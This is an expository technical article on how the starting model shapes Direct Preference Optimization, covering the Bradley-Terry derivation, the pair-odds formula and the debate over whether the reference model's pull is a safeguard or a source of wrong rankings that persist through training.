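# How the Starting Model Limits What Pairwise Preference Training Can Change

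## Preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and the two roles of the starting model

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a chatbot or other language model. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, DPO.

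DPO starts with a model that can already answer questions, and the trained model tends to keep much of the starting model's behavior. Sometimes it still gives a higher probability to the response that the preference pairs mark as worse. Some researchers see this dependence on the starting model as a safeguard, while others see it as a failure to correct that model's errors. This dependence may come from a gap in the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), or from models and training runs too limited to do what the theory assumes.

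A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pretraining on a very large body of text first sets these probabilities, producing a model that continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then goes on to the governor of Florida and fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stops.

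Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step in turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. This teaches format and basic instruction-following, but the training data contains only responses to imitate. A preference pair also contains a response to avoid, and people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Many current datasets take their labels from a strong language model instead of a person.

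### From comparisons to rewards

To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about where they come from. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, after R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, who published it in 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends on the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

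Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance.

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, so no number of comparisons can determine a reward's absolute level. The difference can be calculated from votes. If 80% of judges prefer the first response, the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward difference is $\ln 4$, about 1.39.

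Before DPO, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fitted a separate network, the reward model $r$, by maximum likelihood, minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over pairs of preferred and rejected responses, $y_w$ and $y_l$, to a prompt $x$. Then they trained the language model to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

### The objective and its optimum

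That second step needs a brake. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text that the judges compared, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint will drift away from such text. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a fixed earlier model, the reference model. Write $\pi$ for the language model in training, which the literature calls the policy (a probability distribution over responses to each prompt), and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model. The objective is expected reward minus a multiple of the distance:

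$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is the average, over responses that the policy itself would write, of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference model does (in logarithms). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further.

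This problem has an exact solution, and everything later depends on its form. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, both terms fit under one expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because it does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that at the cost of a constant $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. What remains is a true KL divergence, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. So the best policy is

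$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A response with a very low reference probability needs a large reward to become common, and one with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

### The DPO loss in terms of margins

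The formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so when one substitutes this expression into it, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The preference probability now contains nothing except the policy and the reference model. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss:

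$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log q(y_w)-\beta\log q(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Training no longer uses a separate reward model or any sampling. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ serves as the reward and is called the implicit reward.

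For the question of what the earlier model leaves behind, it helps to regroup the four log-probabilities by model. Call $m_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ the policy margin, and the same difference under the reference model, $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference margin. Then the loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues compute the margin this way in the code published with their paper. A positive margin means that the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. A "wrong pair" is one with a negative reference margin, which means that the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability.

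The loss rewards the policy for raising its margin above the reference margin, even if it still ranks the pair incorrectly. Suppose a pair has a reference margin of −10 and training raises the policy margin to −4. The implicit reward now favours the preferred response, but the policy still makes the rejected response about 55 times as probable as the preferred one. In papers, "accuracy" may refer to the share of pairs for which $m_\theta$ exceeds $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ (implicit-reward accuracy) or the share for which it exceeds zero (ranking accuracy).

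When the policy begins as an exact copy of the reference model, the two margins are equal on every pair, so the loss is $\ln 2$ whether the reference model ranks the pair correctly or badly wrong. The gradient gives the direction and size of each training step. For each pair, it pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, which starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair. The reference margin enters the gradient only through this weight, so it affects how strong the push is and when it fades.

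### An example with three responses

Suppose one prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. Of the people asked to compare A with B, 80% prefer A. Nobody compares C with A or B.

The reference margin for A over B is $\ln(0.05/0.60)$, about −2.48, so this is a wrong pair by a factor of twelve. The votes imply a reward difference of 1.39 in favour of A. The DPO loss is lowest when the pushes from the two groups of voters balance, which happens when $\sigma(\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}))=0.8$. That gives

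$$m_\theta=-2.48+\frac{1.39}{\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, the policy margin is about −1.10, so the policy still makes B three times as probable as A, even though the loss is at its minimum and the fit to the votes is perfect. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, A is more than 87,000 times as probable as B. A small $\beta$ does not guarantee such a reversal in practice, because real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and margins summed over that many tokens can be far larger than 2.48 in either direction.

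The answer is finite only because 20% of people disagree. If everyone preferred A, the loss would keep falling however large the margin grew. The same is true of a pair with only one label, taken by itself.

The example also shows that the DPO loss is unconstrained in the sense that it fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's. C appears in no pair, so its reward could be anything, and each value gives a different optimum of the original objective. With $\beta=1$ and a reward for C equal to that of B, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.17, 0.52 and 0.30. Raising C's reward by 2.3 changes these to about 0.05, 0.14 and 0.81. The DPO loss is the same for both policies because B is three times as probable as A in each.

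The derivation also optimizes over all possible probability distributions, which Rafailov and colleagues call a "general non-parametric policy class". A policy in this class can change its probabilities on one prompt without changing them on any other. A neural network can't be relied on to do that, because the same parameters produce its responses to every prompt and a training run takes a limited number of steps. Rafailov and colleagues prove that their implicit reward can represent any set of reward differences, provided that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. This guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but not that training a particular network on a particular set of pairs will find it.

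### Starting weights and reference model

DPO normally uses the supervised fine-tuned model in two roles. Training starts from its weights, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model in the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual practice, inherited from RLHF. Because one model usually fills both roles, it's easy to write "the reference model" for either of them, and many arguments about DPO go wrong by confusing the two.

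The reference model contributes only one number per pair to the loss, the reference margin. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recommends computing the reference log-probabilities once and storing them, which cuts peak memory by about half. Deleting the reference model after that would not change the training run. In the three-response example, C's figure of 0.35 never enters the loss.

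The starting weights set the policy's probabilities at the first step, including those of responses that appear in no pair. They also affect how changing the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. If C still has a probability near 0.35 after training, that is because the policy started there and training happened not to move it, not because the reference term held it there.

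A researcher who replaces the supervised model with a better one and gets better results after DPO has therefore changed two things, the reference margins and the starting weights, and can't tell from the result alone which mattered. Separating their effects requires holding the starting weights fixed and swapping the stored margins, or the reverse. The loss permits this, but the policy and the reference model then differ from the first step, so the pairs no longer all begin with a loss of $\ln 2$.

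The model that wrote the responses in the pairs can be a third model, separate from these two. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote them, but their dialogue data came from an unknown language model, so they made a substitute by fine-tuning a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on the preferred responses alone. Developers who use public preference datasets are often in the same position.

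### Pairwise losses in the recipes of 2025 and 2026

Published recipes still use DPO, mostly as a short stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) treats it as a way to gain capability, pairing good responses with deliberately poor ones. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AMD model trained with DPO on the Olmo preference data, starting from the supervised checkpoint. DPO at first lowered the model's scores, until the team switched off a load-balancing mechanism that was rerouting tokens among the model's sub-networks. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) also places DPO after supervised fine-tuning, and *Limite 1B* (2026) uses it for one epoch after distillation from a larger model, with the implicit reward averaged over the length of the response. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025)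 reports a DPO experiment with only about 50,000 samples, aimed at reducing calls to tools that don't exist. Other recipes leave DPO out. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and NVIDIA's later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) list supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from specialist models, while *Rufus-Air* (2026) prefers reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the feedback applies to the policy's own responses. Lambert thinks that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can achieve better results. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the leading proprietary models use a pairwise loss, because their developers do not publish full recipes.

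## The view that dependence on the reference model is a safeguard

A preference dataset contains very few of the responses that a language model could write. The dialogue data in the original DPO experiments has about 170,000 conversations, each ending in one pair of responses, and every other possible reply is unlabelled. People who defend dependence on the reference model argue that its probability for an unlabelled response reflects a very large body of text, while a reward learned from comparisons is an extrapolation. They conclude that training should move the model only as far as the comparisons justify.

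According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL constraint keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it also preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. They also describe preference training as selecting from what the model has already learned. For example, pretraining data contain common programming mistakes and some rare, high-quality code, and a coding assistant should recognise the mistakes but write like the good code. If the starting model already has the desired ability, training only has to make the model use it more consistently, and a pull towards the reference model does little to hinder this.

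Their experiment on film reviews follows the same thinking. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, yet they still compared methods by the reward each one reached at a given KL distance from the reference model. They write that a slightly higher reward at a much greater distance is not necessarily desirable. Since the reward had no errors to exploit, their concern must be about other qualities that the policy could lose as it moves away from the reference model.

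*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the reference distribution as "a language prior and a trust region". It is a prior because it gives sensible probabilities to text that the comparisons don't cover, and a trust region because it marks the region where the reward is worth optimising.

The argument also applies to methods without a separate reward model. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that a policy trained on fixed pairs can reach a low loss and still favour bad responses outside the data, because the training pairs don't penalise them. They suggest regularising towards a reference policy or, where possible, using fresh samples. They assume only that the initial policy behaves acceptably in some respects.

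### Learned rewards under optimisation

The best evidence for the safeguard comes from reinforcement learning against a learned reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained summarisation models with a range of KL penalties and compared the results with human preferences. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse even as the reward model predicted more gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. On ordinary summaries, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labelers nearly as often as they agreed with each other, which was 66.9% of the time. But that accuracy may not extend to the unusual text that heavy optimisation produces.

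*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyses the problem mathematically for a finite set of responses. Fitting the rewards by maximum likelihood to a limited number of comparisons and then loosening the KL constraint leads to the same rise and fall in true reward. The reason is clearest in the extreme case where a mediocre response wins its only comparison by chance. Its fitted reward can then be unlimited, and an unconstrained policy would give it all the probability.

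Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the pull towards a reference model with an entropy bonus, which favours policies that spread their probability over many responses. Their policies, which generated new responses during training, frequently over-optimised the reward, in some configurations even at low learning rates, while KL-constrained training stayed stable. This suggests that encouraging variety is not enough to prevent over-optimisation and that staying close to a particular model helps. But the experiments grew out of SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a loss for fixed pairs that performs well without a reference model. The result therefore supports the safeguard view more for online reinforcement learning than for DPO.

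*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) complicates this view even for online training. Its experiments used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so the true reward could be measured throughout training. A stronger KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would, but did not raise the score at any given KL distance. The researchers warn that this result could depend heavily on hyperparameters. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference model without making the policy better at a given distance.

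*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge". Restricting the policy to a smaller region doesn't correct a faulty reward, so improving the reward is more direct. The paper also cites large reinforcement-learning runs that succeeded without any KL penalty. One of them used rule-based rewards, which can check, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. Such a rule doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point, so that run's success does little to weaken the argument for KL control with learned rewards.

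### The report of degeneration

Rafailov and colleagues also report that a naive version of DPO, without the weight on each pair's gradient, can make the model degenerate. When asked to summarise a Reddit post about a relationship, a model trained this way produced "girl" and then "when" over and over.

The experiment doesn't establish that the reference model prevents this collapse, even though the weight contains the reference margin. The comparison method, unlikelihood training, raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without any such weight. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the push against the rejected response never fades. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the collapse to this unconstrained minimisation. A fairer test would use a loss of $-\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta)$, which omits the reference model but keeps a weight that fades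 as the policy margin grows. SimPO uses a loss close to this one and does not collapse in this way.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express a milder form of the worry. They speculate that once a policy is far from the reference model, widening the margins further can damage its ability to write, which comes mostly from pretraining. But they measured distance from the starting weights, so their evidence supports staying near those weights and does not show whether the reference term keeps a policy there.

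### The pair-odds formula

The closed-form optimum gives an exact measure of how much of the reference model's ranking should survive. Writing it out for two responses to the same prompt and dividing one by the other cancels $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta}$$

Let $\alpha$ be the share of people who prefer $y_w$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\alpha=\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which means that $e^{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Substituting this gives

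$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Chen and colleagues prove that, for both RLHF and DPO, the optimal model's odds of producing one response rather than another equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the $1/\beta$ power of the human preference odds. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and the true value of $\alpha$, the proportion of people who prefer the first response.

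With $\beta=1$, the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule for odds, which multiplies the prior odds by the weight of the evidence to get the updated odds. The reference model acts as the prior and the vote as the evidence. The safeguard view is most appealing in this case, because a single vote shouldn't overturn a strong, well-founded prior. With $\beta=0.1$, however, the same vote counts as much as ten independent pieces of evidence.

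In the example with three responses, the reference odds of A against B are 1:12 and the human odds are 4:1. The ranking flips when $4^{1/\beta}$ exceeds 12, which requires $\beta$ below $\ln 4/\ln 12$, or about 0.56. The table applies the formula to this pair and to a pair with the same human odds but a reference margin of −20.

| $\beta$ | Factor from a 4:1 vote | Optimal odds, starting from 1:12 | Optimal odds, starting from a margin of −20 |
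|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1:3 | 1:121 million |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4:3 | 1:30 million |
| 0.1 | about 1.05 million | about 87,000:1 | 1:463 |
| 0.05 | about 1.1 trillion | about 92 billion:1 | about 2,270:1 |

Rafailov and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.5 for summarisation. At their default of 0.1, the vote on A and B far outweighs the reference model's preference, but the same vote would not overturn a reference margin of −20. Overturning that margin would require $\beta$ below about 0.07, or a vote of more than 88% at $\beta=0.1$. Some pull toward the reference model seems useful in practice, since *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that weakening it generally helped only up to a point.

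Length alone can produce a margin of −20, which might otherwise look like overwhelming evidence from the reference model. If one response has 29 extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, those tokens lower its log-probability by about 20. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer, and that the pairs hardest to flip are substantially longer than the easy ones. In these cases, the pull toward the reference model may preserve an effect of length rather than useful information about quality.

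In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) accept that the reference model stabilises training, but argue that its pull helps only where it agrees with the labels. On UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, they found that even a reference model already trained on preferences with SimPO disagreed with the labels on about 45% of pairs. A defender of the safeguard can answer that some of those labels are mistakes. The low agreement between labelers in the summarisation project makes that plausible, although nobody could tell from the margins which labels to distrust.

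### The pull vanishes when every label agrees

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider the case where everyone, rather than 80% of people, prefers A to B. Then $\alpha=1$ and the human odds are infinite. The odds remain infinite when raised to the power $1/\beta$ for any positive $\beta$, so the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero whether $\beta$ is 0.1 or 100.

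Real unanimity may be rare, but small samples can easily look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three people chosen at random will all pick A about half the time, and a single person's label is always unanimous. Chen and colleagues observe that most preference datasets have only one rater per pair or publish only the aggregated choice. They also distinguish a true consensus from a single label, which is just a poor estimate of $\alpha$, but the DPO loss treats the two the same way.

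According to Azar and colleagues, ordinary RLHF avoids much of this problem almost by accident. Its fitted rewards should also grow without bound on one-sided labels, but developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so the reward gap stays finite and the KL penalty can balance it. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection. $\beta$ still has an effect if training stops early. To bring the loss on a one-sided pair down to 0.01, the policy margin has to exceed the reference margin by about 46 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and by about 4.6 if it is 1. $\beta$ therefore affects how far the policy has moved at a given loss, but not the limit it approaches if training continues.

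Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with a policy over three responses. The data contained each pair once, with the first response beating both others and the second beating the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the first response at every regularisation strength they tried. They also showed that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins towards zero. They expected this to be much more common in real data, where many responses appear in only one comparison.

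The safeguard should matter most for such rarely compared responses, and Azar and colleagues say the policy should stay close to the reference model on them "for safety". They share the defenders' goal but argue that DPO's loss doesn't achieve it.

### IPO and its bounded target

Azar and colleagues attribute the failure to how the objective measures improvement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper bound. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% increases the log-odds as much as raising it from 50% to about 91%, and raising it to 100% increases them infinitely.

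Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), uses the probability of winning itself. The optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{p/\beta}$, where $p$ is the response's chance of beating another response from the policy that generated the data, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Two such chances differ by at most 1, so the preference term that the KL penalty counteracts is always finite, and preferences can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$.

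For a labelled pair, IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one (Azar and colleagues write $\tau$ for $\beta$):

$$\left(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The factor of one half comes from using every pair in both orders. One order sets a target of $1/\beta$ for the difference between the margins and the other sets a target of 0, so the best compromise is halfway. DPO's loss keeps falling as this difference grows, whereas IPO's loss rises once the difference passes $1/(2\beta)$, and the gradient then pushes the policy back towards the reference model. Calandriello and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that the minimiser of DPO's loss on actual data lacks this property.

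With $\beta=0.1$, the target difference is 5. If every label favours A over B, IPO raises the policy margin from −2.48 to about 2.52, making A about 12 times as probable as B. DPO has no finite solution in this case. If 20% of the labels favour B, the best difference under IPO falls to 3, which makes A about 1.7 times as probable as B. The two methods use $\beta$ on different scales, so comparing these results with DPO's 87,000 doesn't show which method trains a better model.

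This restraint also makes it harder to correct pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, because the pull that protects the policy from one unreliable label resists a correct label just as strongly. Even with unanimous labels, IPO flips a ranking only if $\beta$ is below $1/(2|m_{\mathrm{ref}}|)$, which is 0.025 for a reference margin of −20. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy margin would settle at −15, leaving the rejected response more than three million times as probable as the preferred one. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small sets of abstract choices and left language models to future work, so their experiments can't show whether the protection outweighs this drawback.

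### What perfect optimisation would change

The theory predicts that DPO should, if anything, move away from the reference model too readily. Chen and colleagues used the pair-odds formula to calculate how many pairs four openly available models would rank correctly after perfect optimisation. They used AlpacaFarm's validation data, for which they had the share of raters who chose each label, and tried a range of $\beta$ values. They replaced unanimous votes with a share slightly below 1 to keep the odds finite.

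At the median across these values, the ideal policies ranked between 93% and 99% of pairs correctly. At the least favourable value, the figure was 67% for Google's Gemma 7B IT and at least 90% for the other three. The actual models, which had been trained with RLHF or DPO, ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. The formula's pull towards the reference model is too weak to explain this difference, because the ideal policies are subject to the same pull and would still correct most of the wrong rankings.

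## The view that the reference model's wrong rankings persist through training

After DPO, many policies still assign a higher probability to the worse response in a pair, and most of the pairs they rank correctly are ones the reference model already ranked correctly. Critics of DPO regard this as a failure to learn the preferences in the data.

Chen and colleagues made the first full case for this view in 2024, using models that are now old. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, and measured public chat models of about the same generation as Llama 2. Two papers from 2026 take the argument further with Llama 3 models. One explains why the training signal weakens on pairs the model ranks wrongly. The other concludes that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough. That claim is much larger and mostly doesn't hold up.

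### The loss at which a ranking turns

For any wrong pair, Chen and colleagues calculate how far the loss must fall before the ranking becomes correct. Write the reference margin as $-c$, so that a larger $c$ means a stronger preference for the rejected response. The DPO loss on the pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m_\theta+c)\big)$$

The logistic function rises with its argument, so this loss falls whenever the policy margin $m_\theta$ rises. When $m_\theta=0$, the policy gives the two responses equal probability and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Any higher margin gives a lower loss, and any lower margin gives a higher one. Therefore

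$$m_\theta\ge 0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{loss on the pair}\;\le\;-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

This is their Theorem 4.1, and the argument above is the whole proof.

In standard DPO, every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on a pair with a reference margin of −10 must fall below 0.313 before the model ranks the pair correctly. For a margin of −50, it must fall below 0.0067, about a hundredth of the starting value. This threshold depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reference margin, so a margin of −100 at $\beta=0.01$ has the same threshold as a margin of −10 at $\beta=0.1$.

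| Reference margin ($\beta=0.1$) | Loss at which the ranking turns | Agreement needed for a correct ranking at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.554 | 57% |
| −10 | 0.313 | 73% |
| −30 | 0.049 | 95% |
| −50 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |
| −100 | 0.000045 | 99.995% |

The last column follows from the pair-odds formula, which implies that the ideal policy ranks the pair correctly only if the share of people who prefer the better response is at least $\sigma(\beta c)$. For a reference margin of −50, the ideal policy still ranks the pair wrongly when 99% of people agree. Training can therefore reach the objective's optimum and still leave a pair ranked wrongly. With a single label per pair, however, the loss can always fall closer to zero, and unlimited training on that pair would eventually correct the ranking.

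When the reference model ranks a pair correctly, $c$ is negative, so the threshold is above 0.693 and any fall in the loss leaves the ranking correct. Because the threshold differs between pairs, the loss is a poor guide to what the policy has learned. At $\beta=0.1$, a loss of 0.5 on a pair means its margin has risen by 4.3, which is enough to correct a reference margin of −4 but makes little difference to one of −50.

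The theorem relates the reference margin for one pair to the loss required to correct the ranking at one moment in training. Chen and colleagues describe this dependence as "highly ill-conditioned", meaning that a modest change in the reference margin greatly changes the loss required. The theorem doesn't involve the network, the optimiser or the length of training, so it can't show that a low threshold is out of reach, and whether real training reaches it is an empirical question.

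### Flipped rankings in nine training runs

To answer it, Chen and colleagues gave each of their three models supervised fine-tuning, then trained it with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies. They used three random seeds per model. GPT-2 and Pythia trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and Llama 2 for only one because of the cost.

They then followed a random sample of 1,000 training pairs. At each stage they sorted the pairs into four groups, according to whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the current policy did.

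In the Pythia run they present in most detail, the loss fell and the implicit-reward margin grew even on pairs whose ranking stayed wrong. At the step with the lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out pairs, a common signal for when to stop training), fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs had become correct. Some pairs had also gone from correct to wrong. The researchers report that their main results held across all three models and seeds.

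The policy failed to correct rankings even on these pairs, which came from its training set. This is less surprising given that most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch. By then, each pair's label had contributed to only one update, in a batch with at least 31 other pairs. Any other change in the pair's margin came from training on different pairs. A large reference margin would be hard to overcome under those conditions with almost any loss.

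Longer training improved ranking accuracy substantially, but only far past the point where the validation loss had begun to rise. Training these networks with DPO's loss can therefore correct many of the wrong rankings, but the networks then fit held-out pairs less well. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective is "ill-formulated" for producing high ranking accuracy in practice. Their runs also fit the explanation that a developer who stops training at a sensible point does so before the model has memorised individual pairs.

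The runs also can't separate the starting model's two roles, as the reference in the loss and as the initial parameters. A wrong ranking could survive because of the fixed term in the loss or because the parameters haven't moved far. The same researchers trained further Pythia models with the reference margin multiplied by factors from 0 to 2, which changes the starting model's role in the loss but keeps the same initial parameters. They used those models mainly to study how ranking accuracy relates to win rate.

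### Public models before and after preference training

The published scores of public models also show how little rankings change. Chen and colleagues measured several preference-trained models and the models they were trained from, using samples of 1,000 pairs from each large dataset. The table gives their accuracy before and after training. Length-normalised accuracy compares responses by their geometric mean probability per token, so a response isn't ranked lower merely for being longer.

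| Model before → after | HH-RLHF test set | HH-RLHF test set, length-normalised | Stanford Human Preferences test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B SFT → DPO | 46.2% → 46.5% | 49.5% → 50.9% | 23.5% → 23.4% |
| Tülu 2 7B → DPO | 46.7% → 46.1% | 51.8% → 51.4% | 23.4% → 23.4% |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 46.3% → 46.2% | 52.1% → 52.0% | 23.8% → 23.1% |
| Gemma 7B → IT | 46.5% → 46.7% | 51.9% → 52.5% | 24.2% → 24.2% |

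No accuracy changes by more than 1.4 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 pairs. The first two rows isolate the effect of DPO. The last two start from pretrained models, so they also include supervised fine-tuning. In further tests by Chen and colleagues, training pretrained models on the preferred responses alone didn't raise ranking accuracy much. The results suggest that supervised fine-tuning has little effect because it doesn't teach the model that those responses are better than any others.

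These figures are weaker evidence than the training runs. Many of the models have no public record of their training data, so they may never have been trained on these pairs or any like them. The total can also stay the same if equal numbers of pairs flip in each direction.

Length accounts for much of the low accuracy. Stanford Human Preferences consists of Reddit comments ranked by votes, and the eight models in the table rank about 23% to 24% of its test pairs correctly. With length normalisation, they rank 42% to 46% correctly. Many of the "errors" on this dataset are therefore pairs in which readers preferred the longer comment. Correcting such a ranking without normalisation would mean making a long response more probable than a short one, whatever their quality.

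### The gap between measured and ideal accuracy

Chen and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between a model and its ideal policy the "alignment gap". The four real models ranked 40% to 42% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, while the median accuracy of their ideal policies was 93% to 99%. With length normalisation, the models reached 53% or 54%, against ideal medians of 73% to 98%. Across both measures, the gap ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

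The ideal figures without length normalisation are probably too high. The researchers calculated them for $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, and reported the minimum, median and maximum. Under the pair-odds formula, raising $\beta$ weakens the effect of the vote, so it can never increase accuracy. The minimum must therefore come from $\beta=10$ and the median from $\beta=1$.

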